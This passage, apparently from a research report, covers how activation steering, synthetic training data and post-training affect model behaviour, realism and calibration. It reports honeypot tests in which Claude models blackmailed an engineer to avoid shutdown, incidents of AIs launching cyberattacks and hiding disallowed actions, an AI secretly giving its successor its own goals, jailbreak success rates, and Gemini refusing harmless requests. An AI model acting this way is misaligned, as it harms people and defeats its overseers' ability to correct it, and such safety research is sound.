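Here α is the strength, and n adjusts for activations being larger in some layers than in others. If α × n is 1.5, an activation of (2, 5) becomes (3.5, 5). A negative strength suppresses the behaviour. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, add the vector at every token of the prompt and answer, in a layer near the middle of the model. Too little strength has no visible effect, and too much produces broken text, so they first find the range of strengths at which the text stays readable.

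Steering, like training, requires choosing what should replace the harmful output. According to *ALTSTEER* (2026), *SafeSteer* pushes the model toward safe content suited to the type of harm. *ALTSTEER* instead aims to keep the refusal and add an explanation and constructive alternatives.

**Side effects on other behaviours.** Ong and colleagues measured how steering one behaviour changes others. They tested 67 behaviours, from conciseness to refusal, on three open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Steering reliably changed the intended behaviour for only 47 to 52 of the 67. For each of those, they generated answers to 96 prompts at five steering strengths, with four samples at each strength. Another model then scored every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours, which showed how each rose or fell as the strength increased.

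Steering one behaviour typically changed 22 to 33 others, with 33% to 50% of the tested pairs of behaviours showing a statistically significant side effect. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points. Random vectors changed scores by only about 0.007, so an arbitrary push of similar size would probably not have had the same effect. One pattern, in which answers became either longer and more detailed or shorter and blunter, accounted for about 64% of the variation.

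Developers often check for side effects by comparing the directions of two steering vectors. If the vectors for politeness and refusal point in unrelated directions, steering one supposedly won't affect the other. Ong and colleagues found that such comparisons explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

Part of the reason is that side effects aren't symmetric. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases. The similarity between two vectors is the same in either order, so it can't correctly predict both effects when their signs differ.

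The paper's own method estimates how steering at one layer will affect later layers, using only runs of the unsteered model. It correctly predicted the direction of 68% to 78% of the side effects it flagged. It is accurate enough to help decide what to test first, but not to replace testing.

Side effects on refusal matter most for safety. Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between a vector's similarity to the refusal direction and its measured effect on refusal. But Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, cite an earlier study in which similarity did predict how much safety a model lost. The two results may conflict because Ong and colleagues had a judge score refusal on a mixture of ordinary and borderline prompts, while Li and Kasneci focus on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training.

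To test whether the refusal direction was the whole problem, Li and Kasneci removed it from steering vectors for corrigibility (accepting correction from people), power-seeking and self-awareness, and checked whether this restored safety. They also tested their own method, CAST, which learns which direction to remove. It looks for the direction whose removal best restores refusals of harmful requests, subject to limits on how much the intended effect may change and how often the model may refuse harmless requests. CAST then rescales the vector to its original length. For example, if the vector is (0.8, 0.6) and the harmful direction is (0, 1), removing that direction leaves (0.8, 0), which CAST rescales to (1, 0).

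The table shows the average share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded:

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Ordinary steering | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| CAST | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

Removing the refusal direction helped moderately on the 14-billion-parameter model and only a little on the others. CAST brought all three models close to or below their unsteered rates. Some cases were worse than the averages. Under ordinary steering, the highest success rate on Llama was 51.2%, compared with 4.7% without steering and 8.3% with CAST. Li and Kasneci chose the three behaviours because they are the easiest to steer. CAST's limits concern refusals and the intended effect, so it could still disturb many of the other behaviours that Ong and colleagues tracked.

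**Protecting everything else.** Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, try to limit side effects in general. Their method, COAST, keeps the activation's length fixed and requires a chosen degree of alignment with the steering direction. Among the activations that meet both conditions, it looks for the one that minimises:

damage = (new − old)ᵀ Σ (new − old)

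Σ measures how strongly the model uses each direction, and each combination of directions, on ordinary text. Suppose one direction has a weight of 9 and another a weight of 1, with no interaction between them. Moving the activation by 0.1 incurs a penalty of 0.09 along the first and 0.01 along the second, so COAST tends to move the activation along the direction the model uses less. Simple vector addition does not account for this difference.

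On Gemma-2-9B, adding a vector in the usual way succeeded 30% to 40% of the time, but performance on other tasks fell by 10% to 20%. For the same steering success, COAST improved accuracy by up to 20% and added 0.9% to 4% to the computation. Nguyen and colleagues report an *attack* success rate, which counts harmful answers as successes, so these figures don't measure how well COAST steers a model toward benign answers.

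Steering is easy to try and to reverse, so it is useful for experiments and for behaviours that a developer wants to adjust often. But applying a vector to every request also changes the responses to harmless ones. Nguyen and colleagues mention conditional methods that induce refusal only for malicious prompts, though these rely on recognising such prompts. As with guided decoding, anyone who has the weights can leave the vector out.

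### Training that makes benign behaviour typical

Prompt rewriting and steering work against what the model learned. A developer can instead change what it learns, so that the benign output becomes the typical one. Tice and colleagues did this with their synthetic documents about well-behaved AIs, which cut a model's rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%.

The documents included news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts and science fiction. In each, an AI faced a high-stakes situation similar to one in the test, chose the aligned action and explained why it rejected the alternative. There were about 2,800 documents, on average, for every question they covered. The held-back questions improved about as much as the covered ones, which suggests that the gain didn't come just from training on close copies of the test.

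Tice and colleagues next checked whether ordinary post-training would erase the difference. They gave all the models the same post-training and prompted them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model with the added documents then chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text. The rate for the model with the added documents had risen slightly during post-training, which they attribute to safety examples that mostly concerned misuse, such as toxic text, rather than deception or power-seeking by an AI.

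Adding the documents only in the last tenth of training gave most of the benefit, so a developer could apply the method to an existing base model instead of training a new one. Average performance on seven tests of general ability fell by at most 4 percentage points. But a model that picks the right one of two written options can still behave badly when it has tools and a long task.

**Falling back on the learned distribution.** *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied that kind of behaviour in Anthropic's Claude models using *honeypots*, fictional scenarios that give an AI a reason and an opportunity to misbehave. In one, the AI could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

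Some Claude 4 models misbehaved in honeypot tests, and Kutasov and colleagues think the main cause was a gap in safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of chats, while the honeypots gave the model tools and a job to do. The model apparently treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continued it in the usual way for such stories. In one honeypot, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had another name. This fits the idea that safety training had linked good behaviour more strongly to the character "Claude" than to AIs in general.

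Training on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI behaves well reduced the average rate of misbehaviour on three honeypots only from 22% to 15%. When the training answers also discussed the model's ethical reasons for its choice, the rate fell to 3%, and about three times as much data lowered it to roughly 1%.

Kutasov and colleagues got the same result by training on conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives careful advice. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of honeypots, and the resulting model also did better on a broader test of misbehaviour. The result depended on the quality of the answers. In the last step of producing the training examples, Claude revised each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

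Training models on a large set of documents about the constitution and fictional stories about admirable AIs lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. In a separate experiment, the benefits of the constitution documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

**How far the training carries over.** Seven months later, Anthropic was still concerned about misbehaviour by Claude. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude and other AI systems had launched cyberattacks on real people and computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. These incidents are one reason Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, now works more on explaining misaligned behaviour, catching it as it happens and predicting how training will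 affect a model's alignment.

Kutasov and colleagues had already found that some safety training works only in narrow settings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained directly on honeypots and almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with the newer methods. Even Opus 4.5 gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what "you" believe, which suggests that it hadn't fully adopted the character.

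In a limited set of tests, mostly on older models, Kutasov and colleagues show that some training data generalize much better than others. Anthropic has used their methods on every production model since Opus 4.5, so the incidents Lindsey describes are a reason to doubt that the methods are enough. Kutasov and colleagues say that their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in other situations, and that they don't fully understand why some of the methods work. A developer who changes the training data should therefore test the model in settings that look nothing like the new examples.

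Once benign behaviour is typical, the model can be safe without departing from the distribution it learned. But someone still decides what counts as benign, now by choosing the documents. For Tice and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions and labelled one option in each as aligned. In one question, an AI designing its successor can give it the developers' goals or secretly substitute its own. Few people would dispute which is better. But Kutasov and colleagues also mention a copyright dispute about AI-generated content, on which reasonable people disagree. In that case, the model is trained on whatever view the writers of the examples think the constitution supports.

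Changing the data can also affect the model's beliefs. If thousands of realistic news articles show AIs behaving well, a model might underestimate how often real AI systems misbehave, and would then report on them less accurately. Kutasov and colleagues made their stories clearly fictional, which may reduce this risk. A model trained on C code with the overflow checks added might also underestimate how often programmers leave them out.

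Changing the learned distribution therefore moves the decision into training, where it is harder to examine. A developer can compare a model with and without a filter or a rewritten prompt in an afternoon. To find out what a set of training documents changed, the developer needs a second model trained without them, and each of Tice and colleagues' full training runs took about 20,000 GPU-hours. Tice and colleagues published their documents, which helps because outsiders can at least read what the model was taught.

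## Checking the cost to realism

A safety change can make a model's outputs less like the people, characters or events they are meant to depict. To measure this loss of realism, we compare the outputs with evidence such as survey answers, a novelist's dialogue or a record of who took part in a battle. We also need to run the unmodified model on the same task, because its outputs are probably unrealistic too.

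For the town where 30% of residents oppose housing refugees, a base model might simulate 20% opposition and its post-trained version 5%. The post-trained model's figure is 25 points too low, but post-training accounts for only 15 of those points, because the base model's figure was already 10 points too low. Without the base model as a control, we would attribute the whole gap to post-training.

The comparison also shouldn't rely only on whether outputs seem realistic to a reader. *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025) notes that people can mistake AI-written social media conversations for human ones, but its classifier identified AI replies with 70% to 80% accuracy, even when they came from the best of nine open models.

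### Villains and safety training

Fiction is a natural place to look for a cost, because a convincing villain has to lie and manipulate. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, built a test called Moral RolePlay from 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. They gave each model a character's profile and a scene, and told it to perform the part as an expert actor. Another language model then listed every moment when the performance contradicted the character's traits and rated each lapse from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). The score is:

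score = 5 − 0.5 × total severity − 0.1 × worst single severity + 0.15 × turns of dialogue

A character who speaks 12 times, with one lapse of severity 3 and one of severity 4, scores 5 − 3.5 − 0.4 + 1.8 = 2.9. The last term compensates for long dialogues, which give a model more chances to slip. These were the average scores:

| Moral level | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Paragons, such as Jean Valjean | 3.21 |
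| Flawed but good characters | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 2.71 |
| Villains, such as Joffrey Baratheon | 2.62 |

The gap between paragons and villains is 0.59, about the amount deducted for one extra point of severity per character. Most of the drop occurs between flawed but good characters and egoists, so selfishness seems to cause more trouble than outright malice.

Yi and colleagues blame safety training for models' poor portrayals of villains. They point out that models were penalized most on villainous traits such as hypocrisy and deceit, which developers train them to avoid. Claude models, which they consider strongly safety-trained, also did much worse on villains than their general chat rankings would predict, with Claude Opus 4.1 ranking 16th of 18.

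Other results in the same study fit this explanation poorly. The two models ranked below Claude Opus 4.1 were DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max, which Yi and colleagues don't single out as especially safe. With reasoning turned off, Claude Opus 4.1's score fell 0.75 points from paragons to villains, and Grok 4 Fast's fell 0.72. There is no obvious reason why safety training would suppress loyalty, yet the average penalty for loyal paragons was 3.43, slightly higher than the 3.39 for manipulative villains.

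Some villains came out too aggressive rather than too gentle. In one scene, a cunning fairy queen tries to charm her way into a rival's tower. Claude Opus 4.1 turned it into a shouting match with insults and physical threats, while GLM-4.6, the top-scoring model on villains, wrote a tense battle of wits. Yi and colleagues suggest that safety training discourages deception more than open aggression. A schemer may also be harder to write than a bully, since a schemer's words have to hide a plan that the reader can still detect.

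The study can't separate these explanations because it tested no base models. If a base model also scored 0.6 points lower on villains, safety training would not be the cause. The judge was also an AI model, and may have misjudged villains for the same reasons that models play them badly. A better test would give the same characters to a base model and its post-trained version, and ask people who know the books to score both alongside the author's dialogue.

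### Where people agree and where they don't

SimBench includes the missing control. Hu and colleagues combined 20 datasets of human answers, covering surveys, moral dilemmas and economic choices, with participants from more than 130 countries. A model has to predict what share of a group chose each answer. Its score depends on the total variation between its prediction and the real shares:

score = 100 × (1 − model's distance from people / distance of an even split from people)

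Suppose 80% of people choose A and 20% choose B. An even split is 0.3 away from that result. A model that predicts 70% and 30% is 0.1 away and scores 67. (The benchmark averages the even split's distance over each dataset to avoid dividing by zero on questions with evenly divided answers.) A score of zero means the model did no better than assuming an even split. The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero.

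Hu and colleagues then compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions, which had been given post-training to follow requests. Tuning raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where nearly everyone agreed, but the gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew. The gain reached zero at about 0.8 on a scale where 0 means that everyone agrees and 1 means an even split among the answers. For a question with two answers, 0.8 is roughly a 76–24 split. Beyond that point, the tuned models scored lower than the base models.

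The likely reason is that tuning concentrates a model's probability on fewer answers, which helps only when people also concentrate on one answer. Hu and colleagues attribute a gain of 6.5 points to other effects of tuning, probably better instruction-following, and a loss of 1.7 points to the narrower predictions. On average, tuning made these models better at predicting groups of people.

Hu and colleagues read the base models' predictions from their token probabilities but asked the tuned models to state percentages in words, because each type of model does best with the method used for it. Some of the difference between the two types could therefore come from how the predictions were obtained.

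*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) avoided this problem by using token probabilities for both. The study compared 120 base models with their post-trained versions on 10,050 decisions people had made in multi-round games, such as bargaining over money. The base model predicted people's choices better in 213 of 235 comparisons. Its predictions were also better about five times as often as they were worse when both models received identical plain text, and again when both received the post-trained model's chat format.

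The result reversed for simpler decisions. Post-trained models won by about four to one on games with a single round and two to one on choices between lotteries. They also did better in the first round of the longer games, before the players had any history with each other. Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training moves a model's predictions towards what people ought to do. People often do roughly that in a single round. But after several insulting offers, a player may reject money just to punish the other side, and a model that predicts sensible behaviour will miss this.

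The largest comparison found a more general loss of realism. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected about 26 million responses from 208,000 participants in psychology experiments and measured how much probability each model gave to each participant's response. Base models beat their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. The average effects were small, between 0.07 and 0.14 standard deviations depending on the type of post-training, but they are growing. Among instruction-tuned Qwen models, the gap rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models kept improving.

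This seems to conflict with SimBench, where tuning helped on average, but the two tests measure different things. SimBench tests how well models predict whole groups' answers to single questions, while Binz and colleagues test how well they predict individuals' choices using transcripts of entire sessions. A model might correctly predict that 70% of people take a gamble but be unable to predict from someone's last ten choices whether that person will.

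None of these comparisons isolates the effect of safety training. In the study by Binz and colleagues, post-training for reasoning and for reading images also made models less like people, and neither has much to do with preventing harm. A developer who wants to know how much a particular safety change reduces realism should therefore compare the model just before and just after that change. Comparing it with the base model is also useful, but that difference includes the effects of everything else the developer did.

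SimBench offers a hint that safety matters for some subjects. Even the best models often did worse than an even split across the possible answers when predicting how people would respond to questionnaires about manipulativeness and conspiracy theories. But they also did badly at predicting which jokes people find funny, and GPT-4.1 scored an exceptionally high 61.9 at predicting responses to a questionnaire about right-wing authoritarianism.

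### Simulated people who are too agreeable

Companies often test customer-service agents on simulated customers. The benchmark τ-bench does this for airlines and shops, with one language model as the agent and another as the customer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated customer with 451 people, who played the same roles in the same 165 tasks, and compared these people with 31 models.

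The simulated customers were too polite and too forthcoming. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people, and only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% for people. A real customer returning a purchase might give just a first name and wait for questions, while a simulated one tends to supply a full name, email address, order number and date at once. When the agent made mistakes, people complained, but the models often politely tried something else.

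All this makes the tasks easier for the agent. It completed 63.6% of them with real people and up to 77.8% with simulated ones, so a company that relied on the simulation could release an agent that fails far more often than expected. On an overall index of likeness to people, the best model scored 76.0, while separate groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

The same problem can defeat the purpose of a simulation. Researchers build artificial social networks to test whether a new recommendation algorithm would reduce hostility, but *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) reports that post-trained agents often drift towards consensus. If the agents don't become hostile, the simulation can't show whether the algorithm reduces hostility. Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), in a review of the field titled *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, attribute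 part of this to safety training, which they say often suppresses partisan conflict. They also warn against instructing agents to be more extreme, because the agents can turn into toxic caricatures. Such caricatures are unrealistic because real opponents of a policy usually have reasons and doubts as well as anger.

Zhou and colleagues didn't pair each simulator with its base model, so their results show the gap but not its cause. A base model might be ruder and still unrealistic, for instance by losing track of the item it was supposed to return.

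A simulation can also reproduce a group's overall result while getting its members' behaviour wrong. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), groups of agents reproduced how cooperation developed among people on a network, but not the range of individual behaviour. Suppose half the people in a group always cooperate and half never do. Agents who each cooperate at random half the time would produce the same total. If a new rule expelled everyone who had ever refused to cooperate, half the people would remain, but soon almost none of the agents would.

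Vaid and Whillans (2026), in *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents*, simulated 300 employees over six working days. They analysed whether 34 models reproduced known relationships, such as more conscientious employees being more engaged. On average, the models got the direction of these relationships right 84% of the time. But the models mostly failed to reproduce how one person's states, such as engagement and trust, vary together from day to day. Anyone who plans to use a simulation to predict a policy's effect should therefore check individuals as well as totals.

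### Training on what people actually say

If post-training makes a model less like people, more preference training usually won't reverse the effect. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains why. Preference training, like other reward training with a KL penalty, reweights the outputs of the model it starts from. Suppose a model matches people, who answer a question curtly 60% of the time and thoroughly 40% of the time. If people prefer thorough answers enough to triple their weight, the weights become 0.6 and 1.2, and the model now answers thoroughly 67% of the time. Its answers have shifted toward what people like to receive and away from what they usually write.

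Preference training could instead correct a model that started out wrong, but only if the preferences happened to match its errors. If 20% of the model's answers were curt at first, correcting it would take a reward that multiplied the odds of a curt answer by six. In three preference datasets, Yuan and colleagues found no consistent evidence that people's preferences work this way.

The researchers tested the theory on answers from Reddit and Stack Exchange, which people had written and voted on. Models that gave extra weight to popular answers during training assigned less probability to new human answers than did models that weighted every answer equally. The same was true of models that gave extra weight to unpopular or random answers. None of the training text was machine-written, so the drop came from the uneven weighting.

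Training on equally weighted human answers worked much better. A classifier could almost perfectly distinguish the original models' answers from human ones. Equal-weight training reduced the classifier's accuracy more than any other method, and made the models' answers closer to human ones in length and variety. The improvement carried over from each site to the other. Asking the model to write like an ordinary Reddit user helped less.

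Other attempts have had mixed results. Centaur, a Llama model trained on psychology experiments, predicted people's behaviour better than its base model on experiments it hadn't seen, by 0.28 standard deviations on average. On SimBench, a Centaur model also beat its base model, but it scored 8.5, while the ordinary instruction-tuned version of the same Llama model scored 16.6. In the customer-service test, four models trained specifically to simulate users or behave like humans scored between 46.9 and 67.2, well below the best general model. Zhou and colleagues attribute these models' low success rates to difficulty following complicated role instructions.

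Training on human responses therefore seems to make a model's output more humanlike again for writing and choices similar to those in the training data, but a realistic simulator also has to understand the role it is playing. Such training could also bring back any harm that is common in the human responses. A developer could keep a separate model for simulation, measure how much of its output is harmful, and not offer it to the public as an assistant. Yuan and colleagues add that a more humanlike model could be better at impersonation and manipulation.

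### Historical pictures and the "factuality tax"

A different kind of safety change has caused a similar problem in image generators. Some developers and researchers add instructions asking for people of varied race and gender, so that a model doesn't draw every doctor as a man. In early 2024, this produced plainly inaccurate pictures of the past.

Google's Gemini drew racially varied groups when users asked for America's Founding Fathers or German soldiers of the Second World War, and in February 2024 Google paused the feature that generates images of people. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google's Prabhakar Raghavan (2024) wrote that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, since someone who asks for football players may want that, but had failed to account for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. He added that the model had become much more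 cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on two other models, DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0. Each of its 756 cases is a group of participants in a historical event, labelled with the races or genders involved. GPT-4o proposed the events and labelled them with the help of Wikipedia. Two people checked 130 cases and found about 93% of the labels correct. The researchers generated pictures of each group with and without a diversity instruction, and a classifier assigned every face to one of seven racial groups and one of two genders.

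For race, accuracy is the share of the seven groups that a picture correctly includes or leaves out. If everyone at an event was white and the picture shows white, Black and East Asian people, it is right about five groups of seven, or 71%. These are the results for DALL-E 3:

| Prompt | Accuracy on racial groups | Average number of extra groups |
|---|---|---|
| No diversity instruction | 64.9% | 1.3 |
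| Asks for people from diverse racial groups | 56.6% | 2.0 |
| The same, with facts from Wikipedia | 68.6% | 1.0 |
| Says that people of any race can have the role | 56.4% | 2.2 |
| The same, with facts from Wikipedia | 69.5% | 1.0 |

The diversity instructions lowered DALL-E 3's accuracy by about 8 points, or one more mistake for every two pictures. Stable Diffusion lost between 3 and 5 points. But DALL-E 3 was wrong about two or three of the seven groups even without the instructions, so they caused only a small part of its total error. The classifier may have made some of the remaining errors, since it has to judge race from generated faces. DALL-E 3 is also a finished product, so its ordinary output reflects whatever OpenAI had already done to it.

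The rows with facts from Wikipedia show a way to avoid the loss of realism. Before the image model generates a picture, a language model looks up who took part in the event and adds this to the prompt. The resulting pictures were more accurate than those made with no diversity instruction. With this approach, the instruction should still work where history doesn't settle the answer, as in a request for a doctor.

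### When the default picture exaggerates

For present-day subjects, a diversity instruction can make pictures more accurate. Nicoletti and Bass (2023), in Bloomberg's *Humans Are Biased. Generative AI Is Even Worse*, examined thousands of pictures from Stable Diffusion. The model had learned a real disparity and exaggerated it. Women appeared in about 3% of its pictures of judges, although 34% of American judges were women.

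Suppose an instruction made half of the judges in the pictures women. The gap between the pictured and real shares of women would fall from 31 percentage points to 16. A developer who measured only fidelity to the learned distribution would record a change of 47 points and might count all of it as a loss of realism. But for a picture of the US Supreme Court in 1900, when every justice was a man, the same instruction would make the result less realistic.

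The right proportion also depends on the request. A publisher illustrating an article about who becomes a judge would want 34% women, or the figure for the relevant country. A school making a poster to encourage girls to study law might ask for all women, and the picture would be no less accurate, because the poster isn't meant to show a typical court. If the user asks for one judge and gives no other details, no single picture can match the proportion, so an evaluator has to generate many pictures from the same prompt and compare the set with real judges.

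## Checking the cost to calibration and variety

A language model makes two kinds of forecast. Its token probabilities forecast what text comes next, and its confidence in an answer forecasts whether the answer is right.

A safety change worsens the first kind of calibration by design. Suppose 90% of C programmers leave out the overflow check, and a base model also leaves it out 90% of the time. If a safety change cuts the model's rate to 5%, that rate is now 85 percentage points below the programmers' rate. Kalai and Vempala's bound on calibrated models also concerns this kind of forecast.

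The second kind of calibration needn't get worse. The same model can still be 98% confident that the unchecked line is unsafe, and be right on about 98% of the questions it answers with that confidence. Making its confidence less reliable would take away users' best clue about which answers to check, without making anyone safer.

Evaluators can read confidence from token probabilities or ask the model to state it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that one can be well calibrated when the other isn't, and that users normally see only the text. Evaluators should specify which they measured.

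### Calculating calibration error

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. To calculate it, we sort answers into groups by confidence, find the gap in each group, and weight it by the group's share of the answers. Here are ten invented answers:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4 | 3 | 75% | 20 points |
| 75% | 4 | 2 | 50% | 25 points |
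| 50% | 2 | 2 | 100% | 50 points |

ECE = 0.4 × 20 + 0.4 × 25 + 0.2 × 50 = 28 points, or 0.28

Average confidence is 78% and overall accuracy is 70%, a difference of only 8 points. The ECE is much higher because it counts overconfidence and underconfidence separately instead of letting them cancel.

The ECE depends on how we group the answers, and falls to 0.08 if we put all ten in one group. Small groups also inflate the ECE. Even a perfectly calibrated model would show a 50-point gap in the last row half of the time, because it would get both answers right or both wrong by chance. A real test needs at least hundreds of answers.

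A low ECE doesn't make confidence useful. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that assigns 25% to every option of every four-option question. It is right 25% of the time, so its ECE is zero. The *Brier score* helps here. It is the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The ten answers above score about 0.27. Attaching 70% to all of them would reduce the ECE to zero but the Brier score only to 0.21. Both would be zero only if the model gave 100% to every right answer and 0% to every wrong one.

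### What post-training does to confidence

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, asked five base models and their post-trained versions 22,267 short factual questions, many of them about obscure people and places. They took a model's confidence in an answer to be the geometric mean of its token probabilities, and counted the wrong answers with a confidence of at least 95%. The table shows each base model's result, then its post-trained version's:

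| Model | Errors at 95% confidence or more | Share of all such answers that were wrong | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 → 1,366 | 4% → 25% | 0.097 → 0.378 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 → 1,768 | 3% → 26% | 0.042 → 0.400 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38 → 596 | 3% → 11% | 0.018 → 0.262 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 → 560 | 3% → 11% | 0.017 → 0.264 |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 → 2,061 | 4% → 23% | 0.066 → 0.371 |

Confident errors rose 10- to 35-fold, and ECE rose as much as 15.5-fold. Confident errors rose partly because post-trained models are highly confident far more often, including when they are right. The third column accounts for this. If a company sent only answers below 95% confidence to a human reviewer, about one in 30 of the unreviewed answers would be wrong with a base model, compared with one in four with the post-trained Qwen3-8B.

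The exact figures are unreliable because the paper's results conflict. In the main results, accuracy fell by 8 to 11 points in every pair, which would raise the ECE of an overconfident model even if its confidence stayed the same. But in an appendix that reports the same two question sets separately, accuracy rises after post-training. The counts of confident errors also differ. For Qwen3-8B, they rise from 50 to 1,768 in one table (35-fold) and from 92 to 924 in another (10-fold). All the tables still show calibration getting worse.

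Some of the increase in confident errors comes from the chat format. Huang and colleagues gave three post-trained models a bare question, as they would a base model. By their own counts, dropping the chat format removed between about half and 85% of the added errors, but confident errors were still 4 to 14 times as common as in the base models. They nevertheless conclude that the changed weights account for most of the increase.

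The study tests post-training as a whole, so it can't show how much of this comes from safety training. The developers of Tülu 3, an open model built on Llama 3.1 8B, released a version from each post-training stage. Huang and colleagues counted 63 confident errors in the base model, 258 after training on demonstrations, 621 after preference training and 852 after reinforcement learning. The last stage rewards answers that a program can verify, such as solutions to maths problems, and has no obvious connection to preventing harm.

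*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) explains why training on rewards would have this effect. Suppose that, given the evidence available to a model, answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B 30%. Training on demonstrations minimises −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q), where q is the probability the model gives to A, and the minimum is at q = 0.7. Training that gives a reward of 1 for each right answer maximises 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), which is highest at q = 1. A KL penalty softens this, but with β = 0.1 the best model would still choose A more than 99% of the time. Such a model answers well, but its probabilities no longer show that A is wrong 30% of the time.

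Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference training, has a similar problem. Its training loss keeps falling as the model widens the gap between the preferred answer and the rejected one. Xiao and colleagues argue that this tendency carries over to multiple-choice questions, where models settle on one option whether or not it is correct.

### Confidence in a model's own answers

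In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) separated the effects of training and chat format more clearly. They gave multiple-choice questions to six base models and their post-trained versions. The average ECE was 0.06 for the base models, 0.19 for the post-trained models with the same plain prompt, and 0.22 with the chat format. Accuracy rose by about five points overall, so lower accuracy can't explain the worse calibration in this test. The format also mattered much less than in Huang and colleagues' counts, perhaps because choosing a letter leaves less room for a chatty opening than writing an answer does.

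They then showed each post-trained model a question with an answer and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The answer appeared either as the model's own earlier message or as part of the user's message. The models were more confident in answers presented as their own, by an average of 16 points when confidence was measured as the probability of the word "true", 18 points when they stated a percentage, and 27 points when they chose from a scale running from "very low" to "very high". Flattery alone would have made them more confident in the user's answers.

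This suggests copying the model's answer into a new user message before asking about it. Doing so lowered the average ECE by 0.10 to 0.26, depending on how the researchers asked. The test probably overstates the benefit, because they asked about all four options for each question and three of them are wrong, so anything that lowers confidence in every option will look like better calibration. Still, the change takes no retraining, and a developer can try it on real questions in an afternoon.

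### Restoring calibration

*Temperature scaling* is the simplest correction. It divides the model's scores for the possible answers by a number chosen to make confidence match accuracy on a set of test questions. With two possible answers, a temperature of 2 turns odds of 19 to 1 into odds of √19 to 1, so 95% confidence becomes 81%. The ranking of the answers stays the same. If the developer applies the temperature to the reported confidence but not to sampling, the outputs also stay the same, including the share that are harmful.

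Raising the temperature improves calibration more in some models than in others. In *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026), a temperature of 1.6 cut the expected calibration error of Qwen3.5-27B from 0.144 to 0.062 on 200 true and false statements, while a temperature of 1.3 lowered that of Gemma4-31B-Base only from 0.077 to 0.075. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, warn that a temperature fitted on one subject often fails on another. They instead train the model to spread its probabilities more widely on held-out questions while staying accurate on the training questions, and report that this carries over better to new subjects.

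Further training on correct answers can improve calibration more. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned preference-trained models on questions from a particular field and reduced their ECE from 14–20% to 2–7%. They expect a limit, because past some level of accuracy a model can become more accurate only by becoming less calibrated.

Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, which had already been through reinforcement learning. For maths and trivia, they trained it on its own correct answers. Average expected calibration error (ECE) across seven tasks fell from 0.163 to 0.034, and accuracy rose from 78% to 82%. With the same data, more reinforcement learning reduced ECE only to 0.135, and DPO to 0.117. Fine-tuning on the original solutions from a set of school maths problems, instead of the model's own answers, lowered accuracy on those problems from 92.5% to 83%. The training data covered the same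 seven tasks as the test, however, so the result doesn't show that calibration would improve on other tasks.

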